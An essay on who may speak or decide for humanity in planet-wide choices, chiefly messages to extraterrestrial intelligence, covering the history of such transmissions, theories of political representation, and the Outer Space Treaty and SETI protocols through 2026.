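# Who may speak and decide for humanity in choices that commit the whole planet

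## Decisions that commit the whole planet

A planetary decision is one that may affect everyone on Earth, that no one can opt out of, and that is hard to reverse. Possible examples are sending a radio message to another civilisation, cooling the climate artificially, deflecting an asteroid and building AI that surpasses people. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries over who may decide for a town, a church or a country, but in those cases some body usually claims that authority. Humanity as a whole has no parliament or head of state. The United Nations brings governments together, but the world's people have never jointly elected anyone to act for them.

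Messages to the stars are a convenient first case because people have sent several and left good accounts of who chose what. Astronomers distinguish the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which they listen and look without transmitting, from messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), in which they transmit before anyone has detected a signal.

### The marks of a planetary decision

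A decision can count as planetary if its effects *may* reach everyone. In *SETI and Democracy* (2020), a paper on how such choices could become democratic, the astrophysicist Peter Hatfield and the legal scholar Leah Trueblood describe the dispute over deliberately messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). Opponents fear that a transmission could attract a hostile species and end civilisation. Supporters answer that radio and television broadcasts revealed our position long ago. If the supporters are right, a deliberate message adds no danger, and the case for treating it as a planetary decision is much weaker.

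Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, takes roughly that view. According to Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, his critics James Benford and John Billingham reply that picking up our stray broadcasts would take an antenna of more than 20,000 square kilometres. Nobody can settle this from Earth, so people can disagree about whether a choice commits the whole planet before they even ask who should make it.

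It is easier to show that people cannot withdraw from such a decision. A patient can refuse a new drug, and a country can stay out of a currency union, but a transmission into space announces the whole Earth, so nobody can opt out by moving elsewhere on the planet.

Some of these decisions are harder to reverse than others. A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so nothing sent later can catch up with it, and a sender who regrets it can only stop sending more. A government that was cooling the climate could stop, but the warming it had masked would then return.

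A single actor can often make such a choice, though the definition doesn't require this, and a choice that took a treaty among a hundred governments could be just as planetary. The question of who has the right to decide is so pressing because people who object can withhold their help from an act that needs many participants, but have no such leverage when one observatory can act alone. In February 2015, 28 scientists, scholars and business leaders objected to leaving METI to "a few individuals with access to powerful communications equipment". Greenhouse warming also reaches everyone, but it comes from billions of separate acts rather than a single decision.

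### Speaking, deciding and carrying out

The debate usually titled "Who speaks for Earth?" combines three questions: who speaks for humanity, by choosing the words or pictures that represent everyone; who decides for humanity whether to go ahead; and who carries out the act. In diplomacy, different people commonly do these jobs. An ambassador delivers the note, a cabinet sets the policy, and soldiers or officials act on it.

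In METI the jobs can come apart too. In 2018 researchers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico ran a contest to write a successor to their famous message of 1974. A team of undergraduates won, and drafted a new greeting with a map of the galaxy and a target star 12.5 light years away. They call it "the message that was never sent", as Rosa-Aquino (2024), in *We sent a message to aliens 50 years ago*, reports; the telescope collapsed in 2020. The students composed words for humanity and committed it to nothing. A company once did the reverse when it paid to have a Doritos advertisement beamed into space. It made a decision to transmit, and a station carried it out, without anyone pretending to speak for the human race. (The signal was probably too faint for anyone to detect at interstellar distances.)

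Answering one of these questions well does not settle the others. Even if everyone agreed that a message portrayed humanity fairly, someone would still need the right to send it. A body with the right to decide could hire any competent crew to transmit the message.

### Representation, authority and legitimacy

A *representative* is someone who speaks or acts for others in a way that counts as theirs. When a lawyer signs a settlement for a client, the client has settled. Theorists disagree about what makes the lawyer's act count as the client's, but they often cite two elements. *Authorisation* means giving someone the right to speak or act for others beforehand, as the client does by instructing the lawyer. *Accountability* means that the people represented can demand reasons from their representative, and can sanction or remove that person afterwards.

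*Authority* here means the standing to settle a matter under some set of rules. The director of an observatory has authority over telescope time because the observatory's rules grant it. *Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, and a person can have authority under local rules without having that right over everyone the decision affects. An observatory's rules can permit the director to use the transmitter, but they cannot by themselves give the director a right to expose other people to the consequences.

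*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decider has the right to decide. Surveys can measure it, and Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned one in Britain. It can differ from actual legitimacy, since people may trust a government that rigged its own election or distrust one that won fairly. Hatfield and Trueblood are mostly concerned with the perception. They suggest, for instance, that a special group of elected representatives on METI could move faster than the United Nations, but that fewer people would regard it as legitimate because fewer would have heard of it. That is plausible as a prediction about opinion, but it does not follow that becoming better known would give the group a better right to decide. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because a decision that most people reject is hard to sustain, but evidence of it cannot replace an argument that the decider has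 the right to decide.

### Who chose the messages

In November 1962, Soviet operators at the Evpatoria radar in Crimea sent the first message on the usual lists of radio messages sent into space. They were testing the radar by sending Morse code to Venus. They sent the word *mir*, which means both "peace" and "world", and a few days later "Lenin" and the initials of the Soviet state. The message contained no claim to represent humanity. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* (Zapp, 2023), a sociologist's analysis of 14 messages sent between 1962 and 2018, reports that the Soviet press celebrated a victory for Soviet science.

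The American messages of the 1970s were more ambitious, and very few people wrote them. The Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, each carried a metal plaque showing a naked man and woman and a map of the Sun's position. The astronomer Carl Sagan received the suggestion only months before the first launch and passed it to NASA. *The Pioneer Plaque* (Rosenthal, 2016) recounts that every level of the agency's hierarchy approved it. Sagan, his fellow astronomer Frank Drake and the artist Linda Salzman Sagan then designed the plaque in three weeks. Critics soon complained that the man raises his hand in greeting while the woman stands passively, and that both figures look white. Zapp reports that the Sagans had meant the couple to look pan-racial and regretted the result.

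Drake led a team of about four for the Arecibo message, a three-minute transmission of 1,679 bits on 16 November 1974. Richard Isaacman, then a graduate student at Cornell, told Rosa-Aquino that Drake had made about 90 per cent of it alone. Drake's daughter Nadia writes in Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message* that he did not want to write it entirely by himself, so he asked staff and students to help. Many accounts also credit Sagan, though Drake denied this, according to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration. There is some doubt, then, about who wrote the message, but none of the candidates held a mandate from anyone outside the observatory and its sponsors.

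The stakes were also low. The Arecibo signal marked the reopening of an upgraded telescope, and its target was a star cluster some 25,000 light years away, so a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years. The Pioneer craft were not heading for any particular star. These messages therefore raise the question of who speaks for humanity much more than the question of who may put it at risk.

NASA wanted a more formal process for the two Voyager spacecraft of 1977. A committee of six, chaired by Sagan, spent most of a year filling a gold-plated record with 115 images, about 90 minutes of music and greetings in 55 languages. Smithsonian magazine's *What Is on Voyager's Golden Record?* names the other five as Drake, Salzman Sagan, the writers Ann Druyan and Timothy Ferris, and the artist Jon Lomberg. The committee let the dozens of speakers word their own greetings, and one speaker of a Chinese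 dialect asked the aliens whether they had eaten yet.

NASA had the final say. NASA's *What are the contents of the Golden Record?* describes the committee as having selected the contents "for NASA", and Hatfield and Trueblood write that the agency vetoed some of the committee's choices. Lomberg (2010), in *Sample Billion Year Portfolio Giclee Print and Text*, says that the only image NASA refused from the final sequence was a photograph of a nude couple. According to Lomberg, NASA worried that the American public would object and that the agency would suffer for it. This was a kind of accountability to American taxpayers, but people in Lagos or Jakarta had no similar influence over NASA.

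In 1999, a team at Evpatoria led by the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev beamed a message called Cosmic Call to four nearby Sun-like stars without consulting other SETI scientists. An American company, Team Encounter, funded it partly by charging the public to include their own text and images. Two Canadian physicists, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, wrote the scientific part. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) contrasts the project with the debate over recombinant DNA, in which researchers from several disciplines discussed and agreed on limits to their own work.

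The same dish sent more transmissions in 2001, 2003 and 2008, and *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) credits Zaitsev with guiding all of these experiments. Their targets lay within 100 light years, so the chance of a reply within a few human lifetimes grew along with the list of contributors.

Zaitsev did care about who contributed. A group of Russian teenagers chose the content and target stars of the 2001 message, the closest any outside participants came to deciding whether to send one. The second Cosmic Call, in 2003, carried personal messages from thousands of people in 50 countries, by Zapp's count. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev presented this as the model and argued that all future messages from Earth should have international content. That is a much less demanding standard than requiring an international decision on whether to send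 a message.

In 2008, A Message From Earth let the public choose what to send into space, but not whether to send anything. Oli Madgett of the media company RDF Digital had the idea, and the social network Bebo invited its 12 million users to submit entries and vote for the best. About half a million took part. The project claimed to be the first to select content for space democratically, which has some merit as a claim about content. But RDF, Bebo and the operators of the dish had arranged the transmission before users voted. UNIAN's *Networking site Bebo beams message to Earth-like planet* reported that voting would run from 4 August to 30 September, that the best 500 entries would be sent on 9 October, and that RDF would pay the £20,000 data cost. On that day the Evpatoria radar transmitted 501 photographs, drawings and texts towards the planet Gliese 581c, according to Universe Today's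 *Messages from Earth Beamed to Alien World*.

The half a million participants were about 4 per cent of Bebo's users and fewer than one in ten thousand of the people then alive. The bigger problem is that a vote on a message's content cannot record opposition to sending it, however many people take part. Someone who thought the transmission reckless could abstain, but that looked the same as not caring.

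Later projects divided the work in the same way. In 2009 the staff of an Australian science magazine picked 501 greetings from readers. In 2013 the Lone Signal project let people send one message free and charged 25 cents for each one after that. A 2016 project led by the artist Paul Quast collected 3,775 messages from people in 146 countries and sent them towards the Pole Star, which he chose for its symbolism.

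Participation narrowed again in October 2017, when METI International, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, and the organisers of the Sónar music festival sent a message from Tromsø in Norway to Luyten's Star, just over 12 light years away. It contained tutorials on decoding, along with short pieces of music that a committee of artists had selected. The signal should arrive in 2030, so a prompt reply could reach Earth in the early 2040s. The senders went ahead less than three years after the 2015 statement had called for a worldwide consensus first.

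Zapp sees this history as a partial democratisation of space messaging, but adds that scientists remain "in the driver's seat" and that the new participants were mostly already keen on technology. He also borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "organised irresponsibility" for a situation in which many parties add to a risk and none answers for it. The term fits because each new group of contributors made it harder to say whose message it was, while the choice to transmit stayed with whoever had the money and the dish. "Democratisation" is too strong for what the contributors gained, since most of them spoke for themselves and few had any say over whether the rest of humanity would be involved.

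### Four further cases

A reply to a detected signal would differ from all these messages because its senders would know someone was there. Hatfield and Trueblood find fairly wide agreement that nobody should send one without consulting the rest of the world. Solar geoengineering means cooling Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, and a single government might attempt it to help its own people while changing the weather for others. Asteroid deflection means pushing an object off a collision course with Earth. Doing nothing also commits everyone, and the time for consultation may be short. A few companies and governments are building advanced AI, meaning systems that surpass people across most kinds of intellectual work, and other people may be unable to avoid its effects.

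## What makes someone a representative of humanity

The six people who chose what went on the Voyager record represented humanity in only some senses of the word. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished these senses in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and theorists still tend to start from her list. Her simplest definition of representing people is making them present when they are absent. A lawyer, a flag and a portrait can all do this, but we judge them by different standards.

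### Pitkin's senses and the Voyager committee

Pitkin's senses of representation include authorisation and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, neither sets a standard for how well a representative behaves. For example, a mayor who wins a fair election and then governs badly still represents the town.

Pitkin's other senses of representation do set standards. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, and its test is accuracy, so a jury that mirrors a town in age, sex and income does well. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept a person or thing, such as a monarch, as standing for them. Substantive representation means acting in other people's interest. The political theorist Michael Saward explains in *The Representative Claim* (2006) that Pitkin thought this was the best way to understand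 representation as a whole, provided that the representative also responds to what people want.

Only NASA had authorised the Voyager committee. American voters had elected the government that ran NASA, so the committee had a weak, indirect link to the American public. The record also carried a message from President Carter, who could properly speak for Americans, but nobody in the rest of the world had given him or the committee the right to speak for them.

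The committee was also accountable only to NASA and the American public. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as sanction from accountability as giving an account. The committee does a little better by the second standard, since people anywhere can now read Lomberg's explanation of NASA's veto.

The six people who assembled the Voyager record did not resemble humanity, and a group that small hardly could have. Hatfield and Trueblood note that the experts behind the Pioneer and Voyager messages did not consult widely among scientists with other views, backgrounds and nationalities. An object can also resemble people, and the record, with its many languages, resembled humanity more closely than the committee did.

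The record's best claim to represent humanity is probably as a symbol. Plenty of people seem happy for it to stand for them, although they could only accept it after the committee had finished, and many others have never heard of it. It is harder to judge whether the committee acted in humanity's interest, because the record was so unlikely to affect anyone's interests. Letting speakers word their own greetings was responsive in a way, but only to a few dozen people. We should expect much more from anyone who sends a message that might get a reply.

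### The dispute over the portrait

John Traphagan, an emeritus professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the record portrays life on Earth inaccurately. The science magazine KUST Review quotes his 2021 article in the journal *Space Policy*, in which he complains that the record shows life on Earth as peaceful, noble and devoted to the high arts, as American intellectual elites define them. The committee left out war, disease, pollution and exploitation, which Traphagan calls "lying by omission".

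He imagines three results. Aliens might look at the spacecraft with mild interest, as we look at a beaver dam, and move on. Hostile aliens might notice that nothing on the record suggests we have weapons, while a map of 14 pulsars shows where to find us. Friendly aliens might decide to visit the happy planet the record portrays, discover everything the committee had left out, and wonder why anyone would send such a misleading message.

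Traphagan has a good case that the record's omissions all flatter us, though omission alone isn't a fault, because every representation leaves something out. His predictions are more speculative. Kelly Smith, a professor at Clemson University, argues that the content of a message makes little difference to the danger, since any signal reveals where we live and how backward our technology is. That is a fair reply to the worry about invasion, but it doesn't address the worry about honesty. A franker record would not obviously be safer either, since pictures of thermonuclear bombs might alarm visitors as easily as deter them.

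Pitkin's senses of representation conflict here. A portrait should be accurate, but someone acting in your interest, such as a defence lawyer, will show you in a good light. Either could be a reasonable aim for a message to strangers, but six people chose between them for everyone, without authority from everyone.

### Representatives nobody elected

In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", meaning that charities and protesters who claimed to act for the world's poor had no mandate from them. Several theorists have since tried to explain what people are doing when they claim to act for others without a mandate, and when they may do it.

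On Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 account, which is the simplest, a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. A dictatorship's ambassador represents their country at the United Nations because the other delegates accept them as its representative, whether or not the dictator had any right to send them. By the same reasoning, someone could represent humanity without any legitimacy. We can therefore use Rehfeld's account to recognise a representative, but not to decide whether we should tolerate one.

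Saward describes representation as a claim with five parts. A *maker* offers an *audience* a *subject* that stands for an *object*, which is a portrayal of a real *referent*. In the Voyager case, the committee was the maker and the record was the subject. The object was the gentle, musical species that the record depicts, and the referent was the actual human race. The audience was whoever might find the record, along with the public at home. Traphagan's complaint is about the difference between the object and the referent. Saward thinks Pitkin missed this part of representation because she treated the represented as already known, when representatives are always choosing how to portray them.

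In Saward's account, people can "read back" a claim by disputing it or turning it against its maker. A claim can also silence the people it describes by replacing their voice with someone else's. According to Zieliński (2024), legitimacy on this account arguably depends only on whether the appropriate constituency accepts the claim. That test works poorly for people who have never heard the claim. In *What's going on in representation*, Saward partly addresses this problem by urging observers to ask whether the people spoken for can make counter-claims. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) raises the related objection that Saward, by concentrating on the performance, risks losing Pitkin's requirement that representatives respond to the people they represent.

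In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Laura Montanaro asks when such claims are democratic. Her "self-appointed representatives" claim to speak for others without being elected or holding public office. The musician Bono is one, because the leaders of the G8 countries received him as a spokesman for Africans on debt and AIDS. She asks who such a representative's constituency is, whether it has authorised them, and whether it can hold them to account, as we would ask of a politician. She argues that people can sometimes authorise representatives and hold them to account without elections, so a self-appointed representative has democratic legitimacy to the extent that the people they claim to represent can do both. Donors are not a substitute for these people, and she warns that an organisation without obligations to those it represents may come to serve its funders instead.

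The philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) argues in *Speaking for Others* that an audience can make someone a group's informal representative. It can do this by attributing the person's statements to the group, relying on them to learn what the group wants, or inviting them to stand in for it. For example, if your neighbour complains on their own behalf at a city council meeting and the councillors take the complaint as the view of the whole street, they have made your neighbour the street's informal representative. The audience doesn't need to have the concept of a representative. Salkin (2021) adds in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* that people can acquire the role without knowing it or despite their protests.

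According to Salkin, an informal representative can influence what an audience believes about a group without the group's agreement, but needs its authorisation to make concessions on its behalf. In 1895 Booker T. Washington offered white Southerners several concessions in the name of all Black Americans, and W. E. B. Du Bois repeatedly criticised his claim to speak for them. Washington plainly influenced his audience, but that does not show that he had the authority to concede anything for other people.

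Informal representatives also have duties. In Salkin's view, those who speak for oppressed or marginalised groups must consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism, tolerate their dissent, and use their own influence against the group's oppression. The last duty has no obvious counterpart when someone addresses aliens on behalf of humanity. The duties to consult and to tolerate dissent apply more easily, though consulting eight billion people is much harder than consulting a neighbourhood.

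### Hard cases

In 2008 a private group transmitted A Message From Earth in the planet's name. On Rehfeld's account, the group cannot yet represent anyone to aliens, since no alien has received the message. If aliens eventually receive it and take it as Earth's, the group will become our representatives only then, many years after anyone could have stopped the transmission. This makes the account awkward to use for deciding beforehand who is entitled to transmit.

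Saward's account applies sooner, because the project's title is already a claim to represent. RDF and Bebo presented their users' entries as the voice of a planet, and people on Earth could dispute that as soon as they heard of it. But a successful protest after the broadcast would change only our opinion of the organisers. The weakness is clearer when we ask Montanaro's questions. Bebo's users authorised the choice of entries in a limited way, but nobody else did, and the organisers had more reason to please those users than the rest of the world.

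Salkin would say the organisers had no power to make concessions for us. On that view, if they had invited visitors to settle in Australia, Australians would have owed the visitors nothing. But even a sender with no authority to bind us could put us in danger, because a transmission can reveal Earth's position.

A famous scientist can come to be seen as humanity's representative without transmitting anything. In September 2010 newspapers reported that the United Nations had appointed Mazlan Othman, the Malaysian astrophysicist who ran its Office for Outer Space Affairs, as an ambassador to aliens. She and the UN denied it at once. A 2011 column in the Spanish science magazine Mètode half-seriously proposed Paul Davies instead, a British physicist who chaired an international group of scientists planning for the discovery of an alien signal. The group had so little money that an amateur radio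 association paid for its website.

Rehfeld's test is hard to apply to Othman because it is unclear which audience was relevant. Newspaper readers may have accepted her for a day, but they had no decision to make with her help. In Saward's terms, the newspapers made the claim and she was only its subject, so her denial successfully contested it. Montanaro would ask whether anyone had authorised her to speak for humanity, and no one had.

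Salkin says the most about this case because she also gives duties to the audience. Before treating someone as a spokesperson, the audience should have reason to believe that the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorisation or would get it. Othman knew about space, but she was unwilling and had no mandate. Salkin thinks that a person with significant influence whom others have pushed into the role may owe the group a public disavowal, unless that would burden them too much. Othman's denial took little effort and worked. A scientist who had just announced the discovery of a signal would find the role much harder to escape, because governments and broadcasters around the world would want to hear from them.

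Hatfield and Trueblood quote Pitkin's view that political questions mix facts with value judgements, so no expert can simply supply the correct answer. An astronomer can tell us whether a signal is real, but has no special knowledge of whether people want to answer it. Someone who speaks for others can also crowd them out. Salkin cites George Monbiot's complaint that world leaders listened to Bono and so did not invite the poor to speak for themselves.

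Saying "I speak only for myself" may not stop someone who sends a signal to extraterrestrials from representing humanity. The recipients might not understand the disclaimer, and even if they did, they would still learn that the signal came from a planet with other people on it. Those people could not send anyone to the recipients to object.

Saward's and Montanaro's accounts are hard to apply to this sender because both look for a claim to represent others, and the sender has made none. Montanaro also has in mind audiences that can make binding decisions, such as states, and we don't know whether the recipients could. Rehfeld's account depends on whether an alien response could count as accepting someone as a representative. It might not if the recipients have no practice of one individual speaking for many. Salkin's account fits the case better, since the audience needs only to treat the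 sender's words as ours. If aliens decided how to deal with Earth based on one person's message, that person would have represented us in her sense.

The sender probably could not plead that the aliens had forced the role on them. Salkin thinks a representative's duties depend partly on whether they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that they had become one. Someone who transmits to another planet can easily foresee being taken for humanity's spokesperson. The neighbour also has a good reason to attend the meeting, because the council governs their street, but nobody has to send a message to the stars. It is therefore fair to expect the sender to accept the duties that come with sending one.

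However, Salkin's remedies assume people can reach the audience. People on Earth could criticise the sender, but someone would have to transmit again to correct what the aliens had been told. The correction would arrive after the original and confirm our location, and its author would also need a right to speak for humanity. Consultation before the message is therefore worth far more than criticism afterwards.

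### Can anyone represent humanity without authorisation or accountability?

These cases suggest an argument that nobody can, at least as things stand:

1. To represent people is to speak or act for them in a way that counts as theirs.
2. Someone's words or acts count as other people's only if those people authorised that person beforehand or can hold them to account.
3. Humanity has not authorised anyone to speak or act for it.
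4. Humanity has no means of holding anyone to account for doing so.
5. Therefore nobody represents humanity.

Rehfeld and Salkin would reject the definition of representation, since both allow an audience to create a representative. They can point to cases in which someone influences how others see a group without the group's agreement. In 2015 Benjamin Netanyahu called himself the emissary of "the entire Jewish people" while warning against a nuclear deal with Iran, although one critic noted that 52 per cent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. His audience may well have seen him as representing those people, but that does not mean his words counted as theirs. I would be wrong to conclude from the argument that nobody can damage humanity by posing as its spokesperson, but I can still conclude that nobody can commit humanity to anything.

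A better objection to the demand for authorisation or accountability is that some people can neither authorise a representative nor hold one to account. A small child cannot appoint or dismiss a guardian, yet the guardian's consent to an operation counts as the child's. Saward mentions theorists who have proposed similar stewardship for future generations and non-human nature. The comparison works for those who cannot speak for themselves, but most living people can, and a sender who treats them as wards would have to explain why nobody asked them. Courts also commonly supervise guardians, so a guardian is accountable to someone, even if not to the child.

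One reply to the claim that humanity has authorised nobody is that authorisation doesn't require a world election. Martin Luther King Jr. never stood for office, but his congregation and fellow activists encouraged him to lead, and he negotiated for the bus boycotters in Montgomery. Montanaro goes further in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, arguing that a claim to represent people can itself bring a new constituency together, which can then accept or reject the claim. Humanity could perhaps become a political body in this way, but it has not done so yet. People in Montgomery could show their support by staying off the buses, but when billions of people have never heard of a transmission, we can't infer from their silence whether they agree with it.

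Some institutions could hold a sender to account. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways of constraining international actors without elections, including pressure from funders, courts, peers and public opinion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An observatory could bar a reckless astronomer from its telescope, and a sponsor could withdraw its money. But these powers belong to particular institutions rather than to humanity, and they can prevent only further messages. Mansbridge suggests relying less on punishment and more on choosing representatives who already share the aims of the people they serve, and expecting them to explain themselves. This approach makes sense for irreversible acts, but it makes the choice of representative more important, and someone would still need the authority to make that choice.

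## Who may authorise a message to extraterrestrials

International law gives nobody the authority to approve a message to another civilisation, and it doesn't forbid anyone to send one. Richard Bilder surveyed the law in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* in 2020 and found no binding agreement that specifically addresses listening for aliens or transmitting to them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds the states that have joined it, but it mostly concerns spacecraft, their crews and what states do in space. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent association of space experts, has adopted declarations that deal directly with alien signals, but they are voluntary.

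### The Outer Space Treaty

Article V of the treaty requires states to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind" (United Nations, 2002), but it gives them no powers and none of the instructions that a diplomatic envoy carries from whoever sent them. The rest of the article is mostly about rescue. States must help astronauts in distress and return them promptly to the country that registered their spacecraft, and astronauts must help one another. The title gives states a reason to save a stranded crew from a rival country. An astronaut who greeted aliens in humanity's name would have no better mandate than the Voyager committee had.

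Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in outer space, including those of companies and other non-governmental bodies. Those private activities need authorisation and continuing supervision from "the appropriate State Party". If that covers radio messages, some government should have authorised the transmission that METI International sent from Tromsø to Luyten's Star in 2017. It is less clear which one, since the antenna was in Norway and METI International is based in San Francisco. Either way, one government could have approved the message without consulting any other.

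Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before it starts an activity that it has reason to believe would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful exploration and use of space. This might cover a message that jammed another country's link to its space probe, but it does not cover danger to people on Earth, which would be the main risk of attracting a hostile civilisation. The article also obliges states to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment, but only those caused by bringing extraterrestrial matter to Earth.

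Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states active in outer space agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about what they are doing, as far as is feasible and practicable. This gives others a chance to object but no power to stop the activity, and a state could arguably comply by reporting the activity afterwards.

All three duties depend on the phrase "in outer space". The treaty clearly covers the Pioneer plaques and Voyager records because they travelled on spacecraft, but a radio message is harder to classify because its transmitter stays on the ground. One argument for including it is that the sender transmits through space to a target there. Another comes from the Academy's 1989 declaration, which describes the search for alien signals as an integral part of space exploration and cites Article XI in support of its own rules on disclosure. If listening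 from the ground is space exploration, it would seem that transmitting from the ground is too.

This reading is too broad. Powerful radars and television masts also send radio waves into space, but local television broadcasting is not considered a space activity. A court could limit the treaty to signals deliberately aimed at space, though the text contains no such test. Bilder writes that the treaty makes all activities "relating to" outer space a matter of international concern. That phrase is wider than the treaty's own and creates no particular duty. It remains unclear whether the treaty covers messages to extraterrestrials. Even if it does, a sender would need permission from one state rather than from humanity.

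The UN General Assembly briefly considered the subject in 1977, and the Office for Outer Space Affairs was asked to prepare a paper on messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. According to Bilder, Mazlan Othman, who later ran that office, said that nobody had followed this up recently.

### Three attempts at a rule, 1989 to 2010

Scientists began to write their own rules in the 1980s. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) mostly concerns how to check and announce a discovery. Under its Principle 8, nobody should reply to a signal until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place, following procedures to be set out in a separate agreement. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who chaired the Academy's group on communicating with aliens, stressed in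 *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998) that the declaration was neither law nor a product of the United Nations, and that adherence was entirely voluntary. He reported that every significant SETI project in the United States except one had adhered to it.

The International Academy of Astronautics' next text, the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), is addressed to states rather than researchers and covers any message, whether or not extraterrestrials have contacted us first. Under the draft, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and other organisations would hold consultations open to every interested state and try to agree on recommendations. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind,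 and the public would be able to read it before transmission. States would refuse to cooperate with anyone who tried to transmit outside this process.

This is the only one of the Academy's texts that proposes a specific body to make the decision. A vote of governments might not really be a decision by humanity, but at least anyone who wanted to send a message would know whom to ask.

The Academy's president, George Mueller, sent the draft to the foreign ministers of the UN committee's member states. A few governments showed interest, but no government wanted to introduce it. According to Michaud, each interested government apparently preferred that another go first. The Academy presented both texts to the committee in 2000, and the second remained a draft.

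Scientists then disagreed about initiating contact. In 1998 Michaud thought that most people in the debate wanted METI, like replies, to require prior international consultation. But at its 2006 meeting in Valencia, the Academy's SETI group removed his new draft's call for consultation before any further deliberate transmissions. Centauri Dreams reports that Michaud resigned from the group over the issue the following year. By then Zaitsev's team had sent its first messages from Evpatoria.

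The Academy tightened the rule on replies when it revised the 1989 declaration in 2010. In the wording Bilder quotes, signatories agreed not to respond "without first seeking guidance and consent" from a broadly representative body such as the United Nations. Seeking consent goes further than consulting, but the clause leaves some doubt about whether a signatory who sought consent and did not get it could reply anyway.

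### The 2026 Declaration

In 2022 the Academy's SETI Committee set up a task group to revise the text again, largely because social media had changed how news of a discovery would spread. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's consultation. The group first asked the committee's members for feedback, and about 15 per cent gave it. In August 2025 it sent a new draft to the committee, a wider list of SETI researchers, a network of early-career scientists, a research hub at the University of St Andrews and about 25 experts in space law. It invited more than 350 people in all, gave them three weeks to answer, and received 30 responses to the main form. Of the 27 people who rated their satisfaction with the draft, over 70 per cent gave it at least 8 out of 10.

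The International Academy of Astronautics' press release on its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026) describes the process as having "involved" more than 350 researchers and practitioners. That overstates participation, since fewer than one in ten of those invited in August filled in the main form. Those who did may have been unusually keen on the project or unusually worried about it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what the others thought. This matters little for rules on checking data, which specialists are well placed to write. Such a consultation would be a poor basis for deciding on humanity's behalf whether to answer a signal, but the Declaration leaves that decision to others.

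The clause on replies caused the most difficulty. The October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 text, while the August 2025 draft offered a less strict alternative for discussion. The September 2025 version took the cautious approach, and its clause on replies was kept unchanged in the final text. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report in *A new version of the SETI protocols* that the committee approved the Declaration in a vote held from December 2025 to January 2026, and that the Academy's trustees then adopted it. They describe the approval rate among voters as very high.

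Under Principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations on whether to reply to a confirmed detection and what to say. The consultations should go through the United Nations and other broadly representative international bodies. Until they produce an outcome, "no reply should be sent". The new wording no longer includes the word "consent", but it rules out a reply while the consultations continue, so a researcher could no longer claim to have complied simply by asking.

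The Declaration is voluntary and, unlike earlier versions, has no signatories. The task group decided that the SETI community should be collectively responsible for the rules, rather than have particular organisations sign them. A government or a wealthy enthusiast with a transmitter could ignore them. Its other rules might even help such a person, because discoverers should publish their data promptly and openly once they have confirmed a signal. That is good scientific practice, but it would probably also show everyone else where to aim a transmission.

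The second gap is the lack of a procedure for consultation. The Academy has again left the details to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement", almost exactly as it did in 1989. Nobody is responsible for starting the talks, and no rule covers what happens if they end in disagreement. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb's experience gives some idea of the difficulty. After 3I/ATLAS, an object from another star system, entered ours in 2025, he speculated that it might be artificial and, by his own account in Watson's *Besser, wenn keine Aliens kommen*, asked the UN to help set up a committee on how to respond to such objects. The UN suggested the International Astronomical Union, which told him that forming a committee would take two years. The object was a comet, and officials may simply have doubted his theory. A confirmed signal would surely get a faster response, but officials would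 still have to work out the procedure while responding.

Finally, a footnote excludes METI as a "separate and distinct subject". Someone who beams a greeting at a star today therefore breaks no principle in the Declaration, but if astronomers confirm a signal from that star tomorrow, the same greeting becomes a reply that nobody should send. The Tromsø message of 2017 was acceptable under the old text and would have been under the new one. The exclusion may have been practical, since the committee had already split over first messages and a dispute about them could have stopped the whole revision. But it means that the rules on sending messages apply only after a confirmed detection, which has never happened, and don't cover the first messages that people have sent repeatedly.

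The Academy's press release set out the next steps: a permanent subcommittee to advise after a detection, copies of the Declaration for the United Nations and others, and a presentation at the International Astronautical Congress in Antalya, Türkiye, which the programme scheduled for 6 October 2026. The release gave no date for the agreement on consultation. *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (Denning, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), the summary for the presentation, repeats that nobody should reply without "UN-level international consultations". The session does not appear to have led to any announcement about how to hold them. Representatives of 21 countries adopted an "Antalya Declaration" just before the congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Antalya declaration backs peaceful use of space*, but that was a separate text, initiated by Türkiye, on the peaceful and sustainable use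 of space.

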